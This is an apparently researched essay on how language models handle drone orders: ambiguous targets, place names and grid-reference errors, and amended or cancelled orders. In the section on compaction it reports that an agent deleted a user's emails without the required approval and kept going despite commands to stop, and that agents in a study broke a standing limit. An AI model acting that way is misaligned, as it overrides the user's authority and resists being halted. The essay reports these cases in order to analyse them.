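Robot dialogues from disaster scenarios are closer to military work than kitchen scenes are. In *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek (2025) used recordings of people giving free-form instructions to a robot, with a hidden person interpreting the instructions for it. Lukin works at the US Army's research laboratory. The team built a collection called SCOUT++ by matching more than 11,000 video frames to the commands and the robot's actions, then tested how well GPT-4 could classify the instructions.

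GPT-4 beat older methods when it had only the text. It did worse when it also received the images, and it often gave vague answers or described things that were not there. GPT-4 is several generations old and later models handle images much better, so this result is mainly of historical interest. But it shows that adding a camera feed can reduce accuracy, so a developer should test a system with and without one.

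Aerial images add another difficulty because many of the objects in them are small. Sun and colleagues gathered 17,900 descriptions of objects in 8,536 drone photographs, including "the white trucks carrying livestock". About 31% of the objects covered less than 1,024 pixels, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. Large vision-language models often shrink a picture before they process it. If a model reduced a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a truck 32 pixels long would shrink to 8 pixels, and details such as a trailer or damaged cab could disappear.

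The number of matching objects also varies more in images taken from the air. Descriptions in RefDrone match from 0 to 242 objects, with an average of 3.8. Sun and colleagues therefore added a component to an existing detector that estimates how many objects a description covers, and they report better results with it. A drone system could use this estimate to flag orders that need clarifying, such as one that refers to "the white truck" when the estimated count is two.

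RefDrone tests whether a system can find every object that fits a description, but not how it chooses when an order refers to only one of them. When a description fits three trucks, the correct answer is to mark all three, and 847 descriptions fit nothing. The researchers also corrected or rejected descriptions that failed to single out the intended objects. A system with a high score would be good at finding white trucks, but might still choose one at random when told to follow "the" truck.

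Newer aerial collections have similar aims. *UniRef-UAV* (2026) also allows any number of targets. It lists small objects, distracting backgrounds and relations between distant objects as the main difficulties in SkyFind, an earlier drone test. *RefAerial* (2026) leaves counting to future work. None of these projects aims to measure how often a system follows the wrong vehicle when several match the description.

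The tendency to choose without asking probably extends from kitchen tasks to drones, because it appeared in models from several companies and depended heavily on the prompt. The rates are much less likely to carry over. When Ding and colleagues tried their models on three outdoor scenes, LLaVA-3D, the best existing model on the main indoor set, fell to 36.8%, while AmbiVer scored 74.6%. Three scenes are too few to establish an outdoor error rate, but the change in ranking is a reason not to choose a drone's software based on indoor results.

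Camera height and movement also affect performance. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, raising a robot's camera by 0.6 metres cut the success rates of two navigation systems by 7.4 and 10.0 percentage points. Blurring the picture reduced StreamVLN's success from 57.0% to 35.3%, and swinging the camera from side to side reduced it to 20.1%. Darkening the picture by about 80% lowered success by only about four points. Darkness would probably do more harm to the drones in the sample order, because finding a white truck depends more on colour than finding a way through a building does.

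A moving target can become ambiguous after the drone has chosen correctly. If the white truck passes under trees alongside another, the drone may follow the wrong one when they come out. An operator who identified the truck at 0530 may have to identify it again at 0540. RoboAbstention uses still images, which cannot show this error. Yang and colleagues use clips that contain movement, but their score does not distinguish a wrong initial choice from a later switch.

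These tests provide even less evidence about camouflage and damage, because none was designed to measure their effects. A burnt truck may no longer be white, and a tarpaulin can hide a truck's colour and shape. An enemy who learns what the drones are looking for could send out several white trucks. People also match descriptions to the wrong thing, as an American aircrew did in Kunduz in 2015 when it mistook a hospital for the building it had been told to attack.

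A commander can reduce the risk by adding details unlikely to fit two vehicles, such as the truck's direction of travel, its last known position and when it was seen there. Wang and colleagues tested the value of a known position by marking the goal with a red dot in the robot's camera view. In a basic version of their system, this raised the success rate from 34.4% to 52.3%. But the position has to be accurate. When the dot was off by an average of two metres, the complete system's success rate fell from 72.8% to 50.6%.

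## Place names, coordinates and grid references

The sample order refers to "the bridge north of Santa Rosa". Before launch, the software can look for this bridge on a map, starting from the town's name. Turning the phrase into a point takes several steps, and a mistake can move the point by ten metres or put it in the wrong country.

### From a phrase to a point on the map

The software first has to recognise "Santa Rosa" as a place name, then decide which real place it refers to. *Should We Ask an LLM?* (Welscher, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate steps. Even recognition can go wrong, because a place name doesn't always give a location. "The Santa Rosa convoy" may have left Santa Rosa and now be fifty kilometres away. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes a system that marks whether a text uses each name literally.

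The software next lists the places called Santa Rosa, usually from a gazetteer, a database of place names and their positions. The list would include cities in California and Argentina and many smaller towns in Latin America and the Philippines. The software then chooses one, using clues such as the drones' position, the area of the operation and other names in the order.

"North of" does not specify the starting point, the angle or the distance. A gazetteer often gives one point for a whole town, so a bridge can be north of that point but still inside the town. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a large test of how language models handle coordinates, counts a direction as north if it is within 22.5° of due north. By that rule, a bridge 25° east of due north is to the north-east, though a commander might well call it north. The rule also allows for an area about 4 km wide at a distance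 of 5 km.

Finally, the software searches its map for a bridge in that area. If it finds two, it has the same problem as with two white trucks. The map may also show a bridge that somebody has since blown up, or lack a floating one that engineers built overnight.

### Shared, misspelt and changed names

About a third of the world's places share their name with another place, according to *Generative AI Experiments*, a post by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news. The share is 48.4% in Cuba, 40% in the United States and 9.7% in the United Kingdom. These figures don't show how far apart places with the same name are. A check of the drones' range, like the Russian system's feasibility check, would not catch an order that confused two Santa Rosas 15 km apart.

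Spelling variations add more candidates. An Arabic or Cyrillic name can have several spellings in Latin letters, and the GeoNames gazetteer lists three to five variants for each city that Truong and colleagues used. Software can allow for misspellings by accepting similar names, but it may then accept a different real place, such as Santa Rita for Santa Rosa.

Governments also rename places, and the two sides in a war may use different names for the same town. Russian forces still use the Soviet-era name Artyomovsk for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, which Ukraine's parliament renamed in 2016. A model may have learned both names in training, but if a gazetteer lists only the current name, a search for the old one will return nothing or a different place that still has that name.

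Some villages, hills and farms aren't in any gazetteer. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) compared ways to locate such places from descriptions that biologists had recorded with their specimens. A method with strict rules gave no estimate for 108 names, and its mean error on the others was 9.19 km, the highest in the comparison. A method based on a language model gave an estimate for every name, but placed two of them, Fog Peak and Rockdale, more than 161 km from their true positions. For a drone mission, getting no estimate would have been better than getting either of those two.

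### The pull of famous places

When a place name is ambiguous, language models tend to choose the best-known place. Truong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of five places was farthest from the others. The correct answer was Rye in Australia, but the model took it for the English town and chose a place in Russia. Models show the same bias when they name the town at given coordinates. For coordinates in Villanueva, Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a town 50 km away. For coordinates in Emure-Ekiti, Nigeria, it answered Akure, the state capital. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found a similar bias in models that guess a location from a photograph. These models often mistook mid-sized Korean cities for Seoul.

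A second place name in a sentence should help a model identify the first, but the model has to use it. The GDELT Project gave GPT-4 a sentence about a school "in Champaign near Plumwood". The model correctly placed Plumwood in Ohio and noted that the two were close, yet still put Champaign in Illinois. Later models may handle this sentence easily, but an order about a small town called Santa Rosa near another small town has the same structure and would make a good test.

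Welscher and colleagues tested nine small open models on 4,381 place names from local news stories. Each model read the story and gave the place's country, state or province, and county or similar district. The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model gives wrong answers or leaves fields blank. The best scores were 0.99 for countries, about 0.92 for states and 0.87 for counties. A model that reliably finds the right country may therefore still confuse two towns within it, which is the error a range check is least likely to stop.

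The results were worse for several places with recent wars. On average, the models missed the country for 58% of mentions of places in Iran and 56% of those in Iraq. They missed the district for 90% of mentions of places in Gori, a municipality in Georgia. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused Georgia with the American state. But a miss in their scoring is a blank answer, and a model that confused the two would more likely have named an American county, so the cause is uncertain. About three-quarters of the place names were in North America, so the overall scores are a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

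Other systems first draw up a shortlist with a text encoder, a smaller program that converts text to numbers and compares them. A language model then chooses from the shortlist, so even a better model can't choose the right Santa Rosa if the encoder has left it out. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested five encoders on a collection of 51,249 places. For a query about Australia, one encoder ranked Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson among its ten best matches and left out New South Wales. Searching all the places at once often led to very large errors. Narrowing the search by continent, then country, then province reduced these errors but did little to help find the exact place.

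### Reading a grid reference digit by digit

A commander can avoid most of these problems by giving a position in numbers. NATO land forces use the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS). The reference article *Military Grid Reference System* gives the example 4Q FJ 1234 6789, which divides into these parts:

- **4Q** is the grid zone. The number selects one of 60 strips that run from south to north, each 6° of longitude wide, and the letter selects a band of latitude.
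- **FJ** is a square within that zone, 100 km on each side.
- **1234** is the easting, the distance east from the square's western edge. With four digits, the unit is 10 metres, so the distance is 12,340 metres.
- **6789** is the northing, the distance north from the square's southern edge, here 67,890 metres.

The first digit of each half counts tens of kilometres, the second kilometres, the third hundreds of metres and the fourth tens of metres. A fifth digit would count single metres. Suppose the bridge in the sample order has easting 2337 and northing 0651, so that it lies 23,370 metres east and 6,510 metres north of the square's south-west corner. The effect of a single mistake depends on which digit it changes:

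| Mistake | Resulting reference | Distance from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| First easting digit up by one | 3337 0651 | 10 km |
| Second easting digit up by one | 2437 0651 | 1 km |
| Third easting digit up by one | 2347 0651 | 100 m |
| Last easting digit up by one | 2338 0651 | 10 m |
| Easting and northing swapped | 0651 2337 | About 24 km |

The swap moves the point 16,860 metres west and the same distance north:

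distance = √(16,860² + 16,860²) ≈ 23,840 metres

Every reference in the table is valid, so a program that checks only the format will accept them all. Misheard digits can produce the same errors. A wrong zone number is easier to catch because each zone uses only some of the possible letter pairs, so many wrong numbers give a combination that doesn't exist.

Soldiers working in the same area often shorten a grid reference to its eight digits, leaving out the zone and the letters that identify the 100 km square. Those digits match one spot in every square, so software has to infer the rest from the mission area. If the location is near the edge of a square, the software can choose the wrong square and place a bridge 100 km from its true position.

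Losing a leading zero can also cause errors. A program that stores the northing 0651 as a number will keep only 651. If a later program reads this as a three-digit northing, it will calculate 65,100 metres instead of 6,510 and plot the bridge almost 59 km too far north. Rejecting references whose halves have different lengths would catch this error, and storing the digits as text would prevent it.

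An MGRS reference also names a square of ground, and programs differ over which point in the square to use. According to its notes, a conversion package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, now returns the centre of the square but used to return the south-west corner. These points are about 7 metres apart for an eight-digit reference and about 700 metres apart for a four-digit reference, which names a square 1 km wide. Two programs in the same drone system could therefore convert the same reference to different positions without either being wrong.

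### Degrees, minutes and signs

Aircraft and ships mostly use latitude and longitude, which people write in several ways. A degree has 60 minutes, so 34°30.5' is 34 degrees plus 30.5/60 of a degree, or 34.508°. A model that just moves the digits behind the decimal point gets 34.305°. This error of about 0.203° moves the point roughly 23 km north or south, since a degree of latitude is about 111 km. If the model reads "30.5" as 30 minutes and 5 seconds, the error is only about 770 metres, which is harder to notice on a map.

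A lost minus sign causes a much larger error. Negative longitudes are west of Greenwich and negative latitudes are south of the equator. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) found that models from several families flipped these signs, for example writing 95.163 instead of -95.163, which would move a point in Kansas to western China.

Models can also mislabel the axes of correct coordinates. Truong and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4.1 converted both numbers correctly but labelled the latitude "E" and the longitude "N". A later program that followed the labels would move the point from Somalia to southern France. Software can easily catch an error this large if it has the mission's location, but an error of 10 km or 23 km may well stay inside the area of operations.

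### Converting coordinates without a tool

No public test appears to measure how accurately language models read, write or convert MGRS references. Truong and colleagues list MGRS among the formats on their project's website, but they publish no separate score for it. Their paper describes conversions between other formats.

The closest military test is *Mil-SCORE*, by Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory. Experts wrote questions about the maps and orders in a training scenario, and a model had to open the right files and find the answers. GPT-4o answered 35 of 60 questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31, Claude Haiku 4.5 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 13. These scores partly measure speed, because each model had only ten steps and the slower ones often ran out before gathering the evidence. The scores also don't show how many mistakes involved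 coordinates.

GPSBench gives better evidence about the arithmetic. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models without tools, mostly with little or no extra reasoning. One task was to convert between decimal degrees and degrees, minutes and seconds. Another was to convert latitude and longitude to or from two map projections, including Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM), the system of metre coordinates from which MGRS derives. UTM answers had to be accurate to within 10 metres. The third task was to calculate the direction from one point to another, given their coordinates, to within 5°.

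| Model | Degree formats | Map projections | Direction from coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 59.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0% | 36.1% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% | 20.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 3.8% | 45.1% |
| Mean of all 14 | 88.3% | 39.3% | 77.6% |

Most of GPT-4.1's errors in degree formats were differences in rounding, such as "30" for "30.0", so the results understate its accuracy there. Its errors in map projections were real mistakes. For a town in Kenya, it gave a UTM easting that was wrong by about 25 km and left a digit out of the northing, which put the point nearly 8,900 km too far south. Converting to MGRS requires the same calculation followed by a choice of letters, so it is probably at least as hard. The newest models may do much better, but a small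 model that runs on the drone is closer in performance to the weakest models in this table than to the strongest.

### Remembering where places are

A model can also recall a place's coordinates from its training instead of reading them from a map. In 2023, the average errors were hundreds of kilometres or more. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) reports that LLaMA 13B, an early open model, misplaced cities by 864 km on average when given no examples.

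Later models still can't recall most positions accurately enough for a drone. Truong and colleagues gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude. On average, the models came within 0.1° (at most about 11 km) in 8.3% of cases, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 12.4%. When asked to name the city at a given position, the models were right 7.3% of the time on average, and the best score was 23.0%. This second test counted a neighbouring town as wrong, so it understates what the models know. Accuracy also varied by region. It was 14.7% for North America, 5.0% for the Middle East and 2.6% for South Asia.

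*The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o 100 times for the position of St Anne's Column, a landmark in Innsbruck, to six decimal places. That implies a precision of about 11 centimetres, but the answers varied between attempts and also had a systematic error. Averaging many answers reduces only the variation. An operator who sees six decimal places on a screen cannot tell that the digits are made up.

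### Working out what is north of what

Models also misjudge where places lie relative to each other. Truong and colleagues note that models tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is actually farther north than Toronto. When GPT-4.1 also received the coordinates, its score on ten such questions rose from 70% to 100%.

Their larger test of directions is harder to interpret. Models chose north, south, east or west as the direction between two named cities and were right 51.8% of the time on average. In a version with coordinates, even GPT-5.1 scored only 70.7%, although it had calculated exact directions almost perfectly. Problems with the questions may partly explain the low scores. In one published example, the direction from a point in Kenya to a point in Portugal is about 321°, which is nearer to north than west,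 but the marked answer is west.

Other tests, whose answers are less in doubt, point to the same weakness. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) found that no model was completely reliable, including OpenAI's o1, one of the best, and that in-between directions such as north-east were harder than north or east. In *GeoBenchmark* (2026), two small models correctly answered 52% to 63% of questions involving one spatial relation, but under 35% of those combining three. Adding "east of the railway and downstream of the dam" to "the bridge north of Santa Rosa" raises the number of relations from one to three, so extra detail that would help a soldier could confuse a small model.

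Once the software has coordinates for the town and the bridges, a few lines of ordinary code can calculate each bridge's direction and distance from the town without a language model.

### Looking places up

Engineers can give the model a gazetteer and a conversion program so that it doesn't have to recall coordinates or convert them itself. The model searches the gazetteer, selects an entry, and passes its coordinates to the program. The program applies a fixed formula, so it won't drop a digit or invent a projection. The model can still miscopy a number into the program, but the software can prevent this by passing the coordinates directly from the gazetteer entry.

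The model still has to choose the entry. If it selects the wrong Santa Rosa, the conversion program will produce an accurate MGRS reference for the wrong town. The humanitarian system in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* works this way and records the model's reasons for its choices, which helps a person check them. The paper warns that the system inherits the biases of GeoNames. *RACCOON* (2025) found that giving a model GeoNames entries improved its precision and consistency on news articles, but the system still favoured places with large populations and missed some locations.

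Giving a model access to a geocoding service, which returns coordinates for a place name, can make its location estimates worse. Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, asked OpenAI models to locate 43 plots of land from descriptions about 300 years old. The best single model, o3, used only the text and had a mean error of 23.4 km. GPT-4.1 had a mean error of 28.5 km from the text alone and 37.2 km when it could also use Google's geocoding service. For o4-mini, the service reduced the mean error from 41.6 to 37.6 km but raised the median error from 27.4 to 33.6 km. With only 43 plots, some of these differences may be due to chance.

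In the logs, when the first lookup returned a wrong place, the model often kept it and averaged it with later results. Old names caused many of the wrong matches. An older program that used GeoNames once matched St Paul's Parish to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. When the lookup service found the right place, it could help a lot. For one plot, GPT-4.1 with the service was off by 1.5 km, while o3 without it was off by 9 km. Modern towns should cause fewer wrong matches than colonial farms, but a renamed village or a hill with only a local name could still be matched to the wrong place.

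Models may also rely too heavily on the coordinates they are given. In *Coordinates from Context*, models had to draw a box around a place that a text described in relation to other places. When given the centre points of those other places, they often used the outermost ones as the edges of the box. A drone system could make a similar mistake by returning the centre of Santa Rosa when the order specifies a bridge north of it.

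A commander can guard against many of these errors by giving both a name and a grid reference. The software can then check whether the reference falls on a bridge and whether that bridge is north of a town called Santa Rosa. If someone has swapped the easting and northing, the point will probably land in a field 24 km away, and the software can report the conflict. The name and grid reference have to come from separate sources, such as the spoken order and the commander's map. If the software worked out the grid reference from the name, the two will agree even when it has chosen the wrong town.

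## Keeping track of changed and cancelled orders

Suppose Raven's drones have found the right bridge and the right truck when the commander sends a second message: "Change to my last: use the ford, not the bridge. All else stands." Ten minutes later, the commander sends a third: "Cancel that change." The software has to combine both messages with the original order to work out what the drones should do now, because neither is a usable order by itself.

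### Orders that build on one another

Armies routinely issue orders in pieces. A warning order gives units early notice so they can prepare. *Classes Of Orders*, a page of US Army training material, says a warning order authorises only planning unless it states otherwise. An operation order then sets out the full plan. If part of the plan changes, the commander issues a fragmentary order, which amends that part and leaves the rest in force. Under an Army training task on a University of Toledo page, leaders address only what has changed in a fragmentary order, and the Defense Department definition in GulfLINK's *fragmentary order* says the order may come in sections.

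Sending only the changes to an order saves time on the radio, but there may be no single message that contains the whole order in force. A unit might have to assemble it from a warning order sent at midnight, an operation order sent at 0300 and four later changes. Software that treats "be ready to cross the river" in the warning order as permission to cross could send drones over hours early.

For the sample order, the correct state after each message is:

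| Latest message | Place to screen | Vehicle to follow | River crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | Bridge north of Santa Rosa | White truck | Not before 0600 unless the convoy has left |
| "Use the ford, not the bridge" | Ford | White truck | Same limit |
| "Cancel that change" | Bridge north of Santa Rosa | White truck | Same limit |

After the second message, software that keeps the old location leaves the drones at the bridge. Software that treats the change as a complete new order sends them to the ford but drops the truck and the time limit, so nothing stops them from crossing at 0530. Software can also mix the two orders, for example by sending the drones to the ford with camera angles calculated for the bridge.

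The software can mishandle the third message in other ways. It might apply "cancel" to the whole mission and bring the drones home. If it replaced "bridge" with "ford" in its only copy of the order, it can't restore the original location. Even if it does restore the order, the drones may already have left the bridge unwatched for ten minutes.

The change is also ambiguous. The original order names the bridge as a place to screen, so "use the ford" could mean that the commander wants the drones to screen the ford, but it could also mean that anything crossing the river should cross there. The table is based on the first reading.

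### How a language model handles a long exchange

A language model does not remember earlier messages by itself. Before each reply, other software gives it the text to work from, called the working context. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a long-running agent's working context includes the user's instructions, the model's reasoning, tool results and failed attempts. When this text nears the model's length limit, the software can discard the oldest part (truncation) or replace the history with a shorter version (compaction), often written by a language model. It can also store old messages and search them when needed.

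Orders alone would rarely fill the context window. At about three words to four tokens, a window of 100,000 tokens could hold about 2,400 orders of the sample's length. Position reports, route calculations and descriptions of video would fill it much faster.

Keeping every message preserves the cancelled ford alongside the bridge, so the model has to work out which one applies each time it plans. Truncation removes the oldest message first, which in the example is the only one that mentions the truck and the time limit. A summary might keep the ford, because two of the three messages are about it, and leave out the time limit. A search for where to screen could find the messages that mention the bridge and the ford but miss "Cancel that change", which mentions neither.

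An instruction can also disappear before it reaches the model. Suppliers' interfaces arrange messages differently, so companies use software to translate conversations when passing them between models. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) checked 685 such translations for silent losses and grouped its repeated findings into 54 candidate faults with 18 mechanisms. Its main example is an instruction given in the middle of a conversation, where a commander's amendment would appear.

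### Tests of instructions that arrive in pieces

The evidence on long exchanges comes from civilian, text-only tests. The best known, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), split 600 instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and commands to software tools. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so splitting the text explains little of the drop.

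The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their early answers. A drone system could do the same by planning a route after the first sentence of an order and keeping that route after the second sentence rules it out. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored when given the full instructions at once.

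Researchers disagree about what causes the drop and how hard it is to fix. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a breakdown in the interaction between user and model, not a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to behave in long conversations as they do with single messages, and concludes that this training can largely close the gap when the only problem is that information arrives gradually.

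In Laban and colleagues' test, the user adds information but never changes it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had the user also change details and switch to a related task. With two of each kind of step, GPT 5.5's score on arithmetic problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Changed details alone lowered it only to 97.0%, while task switches alone lowered it to 87.5%. "Use the ford, not the bridge" changes a detail, so these results are fairly reassuring about the second message in the example.

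They are less informative about the third. Every conversation in that test ends with the original task, so the latest value given for a detail is always the right one. A model could do well by using whatever place it saw last. After "Cancel that change", a model that does this could send the drones to the ford, because the cancellation names no place.

The number of rules in force also matters. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with rules about the form of the answers. Another language model judged whether each answer obeyed them. Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns when there was one fixed rule, and by 63% when the user added rules one at a time, up to three. With added rules, accuracy fell by 40% even for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

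When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, though it then fell faster than before. This suggests that a commander who has sent several amendments should reissue the complete order. The full order would take longer to send, but it would also update any drone that had missed an amendment.

### Tests of changed and cancelled instructions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to "Cancel that change" in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They adapted 414 of the tasks from Laban and colleagues and created several versions of each conversation. In one, the user proposes a change and then accepts it. In another, the user proposes the same change and then rejects it, so the original answer is still correct. A third version adds two harmless clarifications, to separate the effect of the change from that of extra conversation.

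The table gives average accuracy for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The right-hand column averages the models' published scores on only the commands to software tools, the part of the test most like giving tasks to drones.

| Form of the task | All tasks | Tool commands |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% | 45.6% |
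| With two clarifications added | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| With a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% | 41.8% |
| With a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% | 40.9% |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores far more than the rejected change did. For tool commands, scores were barely lower with a rejected change than with two clarifications, so most of the extra loss there may come from the longer conversation. The newest models' scores also varied by task. When the task was spread over several turns, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% on programming but 41% on tool commands.

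The content of the wrong answers is better evidence that models confuse which instruction applies. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model got right in the plain conversation but wrong after the user rejected a change. In 59.6% of these errors, the answer included the rejected proposal. After an accepted change, 31.0% of the new errors included the old requirement. Accuracy fell further when the user rejected several proposals. Four rejected one after another cut accuracy by 20.8 percentage points in four of the models, compared with 8.1 points for four sets of clarifications. A commander who thinks aloud on the radio about possible crossing points could therefore confuse the software without changing the order.

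In this test, the changes that the user rejects are only proposals and never take effect. The commander in the example, however, orders the change and cancels it later, when the software may already have planned a route to the ford. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to this example, because the user asks for several small extra functions in a program and withdraws one of them after a delay. The small model Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when there were two such requirements and in 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models never included it.

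Old information can affect a model even when its final answer is correct. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", then measured how likely they were to continue with each day. In eight of them, the cancelled statement raised the odds of the old day against the new one by a factor of about 1.8 to 10, compared with a text in which Thursday was the day of a different event, though the correct day could still be more likely. In six models, the old day influenced the answer through the words that came after it, including the correction itself. Telling a model to ignore an old message may therefore work less well than removing the message before the model reads the rest.

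### Summaries that drop limits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to a standing limit when software summarises a long session. They told an agent to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user approved. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, a language model summarised it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

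The summary omitted the limit in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the limit. When the user repeated the limit right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction was the main problem, but the agent sometimes disobeyed it even when it was in the context.

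Wang and colleagues based the experiment on a real incident. Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, had given an agent called OpenClaw nearly the same limit. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she said this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent also carried on despite repeated commands to stop. The reports do not establish why. One possible reason is that an agent running a series of commands does not process new messages until the series ends, so a drone system needs a way for "cancel" to interrupt a task already under way.

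In a wider test with different conversations and summarising models, the summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of real programming sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In the sample order, "screen the bridge" is the job and "do not cross the river before 0600" limits how to do it, so the time limit is probably the part a summary is most likely to drop.

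Summarising conversations earlier might help. In one set of conversations, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of limits when the conversations were 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as they grew. Using a separate program to collect the limits and add them to the end of each summary was more dependable. It kept over 90% of the limits, and models then followed them in 93% to 96% of cases.

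### Late, repeated and missing messages

The tests above deliver every message once and in the right order. Military radio often doesn't, and the Pentagon's orchestrator has to work with intermittent communications. If "Cancel that change" arrives before the change, the software has nothing to cancel. It then sends the drones to the ford when the change arrives. If the cancellation arrives twice, the software may undo an earlier amendment as well. Repeats also cause problems for relative instructions, because a drone that receives "move 500 metres east" twice may move a kilometre. Repeating "go to the ford" doesn't change where the drone ends up.

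Numbering the messages prevents many of these errors. If the second message is "change 1 to order 7" and the third is "cancel change 1 to order 7", the software can discard duplicates and hold an early cancellation until the matching change arrives. Timestamps can also put messages in order, but the software can't use them to detect that one is missing.

Several people may have the authority to change an order. Suppose a company commander orders the drones to the ford while a battalion commander, working from the same original order, sends them to a hill. If the software obeys whichever message arrives last, radio delay could determine where the drones go. If each message includes the version it changes, the software can detect that both changes are to the original order, then apply a rule about who takes priority or ask for clarification. Even "change to my last" depends on the software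 correctly identifying the speaker. US Army units have had trouble when several command posts each issued fragmentary orders, especially when the posts used the same order numbers, so the numbers should come from a single source.

If only one of two drones receives an amendment, the group can split, with one drone watching the ford and the other the bridge, each correctly following the order it has. A drone can detect a missed change from a gap in the message numbers, but only when a later message arrives. Regular broadcasts of the current version number would let it detect the change sooner, though jamming can block these too.

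The commander therefore has to decide in advance what a drone should do after a long silence. Keeping the ban on crossing is usually safer, because a drone that waits too long can still cross later. Staying at the bridge is harder to judge, because there may be nobody watching the ford.

### A separate record of the current order

A developer can avoid relying on the conversation by storing the order in a separate, versioned record. For the sample order, it might look like this:

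| Version | Based on | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Full original order | Replaced |
| 2 | 1 | Place to screen: bridge to ford | Replaced |
| 3 | 2 | Place to screen: ford to bridge | In force |

The language model interprets each message and proposes changes to particular fields. Ordinary code applies the changes, copies every other field exactly and saves the complete order as a new version. Carrying out "all else stands" then no longer depends on the model's memory, and the cancellation can restore the bridge because version 1 still exists. The operator can check the whole current order on a screen or in a read-back, including the parts the latest message did not mention.

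Free dialogue is more flexible than a record of orders. A commander can say "go back to the bridge if the ford is flooded" even if the designers didn't foresee such a condition, while a record needs a field for it. With a record, the model also has to decide which messages are orders. It could mistake a comment like "We should have used the ford" for a change and record it as a new version of the order.

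A small model may not be able to keep the record itself. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to write out the rules in force before each answer. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, and it obeyed fewer current rules than when it answered without writing a list. After training, its lists were correct for 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the untrained model. Further training on examples of this mistake reduced the error below its original rate. Even then, the model completed only 55% of such conversations without breaking a current rule or following a withdrawn one.

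The contents of the record also matter. In a test that included unfamiliar kinds of rule, the untrained model followed withdrawn rules 13.0% of the time without a record. With a correct list of the current rules, it followed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time, but it obeyed 87.7% of the current rules, up from 79.9%. When the list also included the withdrawn rules, marked as not to be followed, the model followed them 38.0% of the time.

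Zhu found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on programming tasks. A one-sentence note about a withdrawal reduced the error, and a full list of current requirements reduced it about three times as much. A cautious designer would keep old versions of orders for investigators but show the model only the current one, and would test this with the exact model used on the drones.

A model can act wrongly even when its record of the current orders is correct. Tack and colleagues restated the full current request to GPT 5.5 at every turn of a test on database queries. This raised its score after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when given the request in a single message. For a hard limit such as the ban on crossing, separate code should therefore check the planned route against the record.

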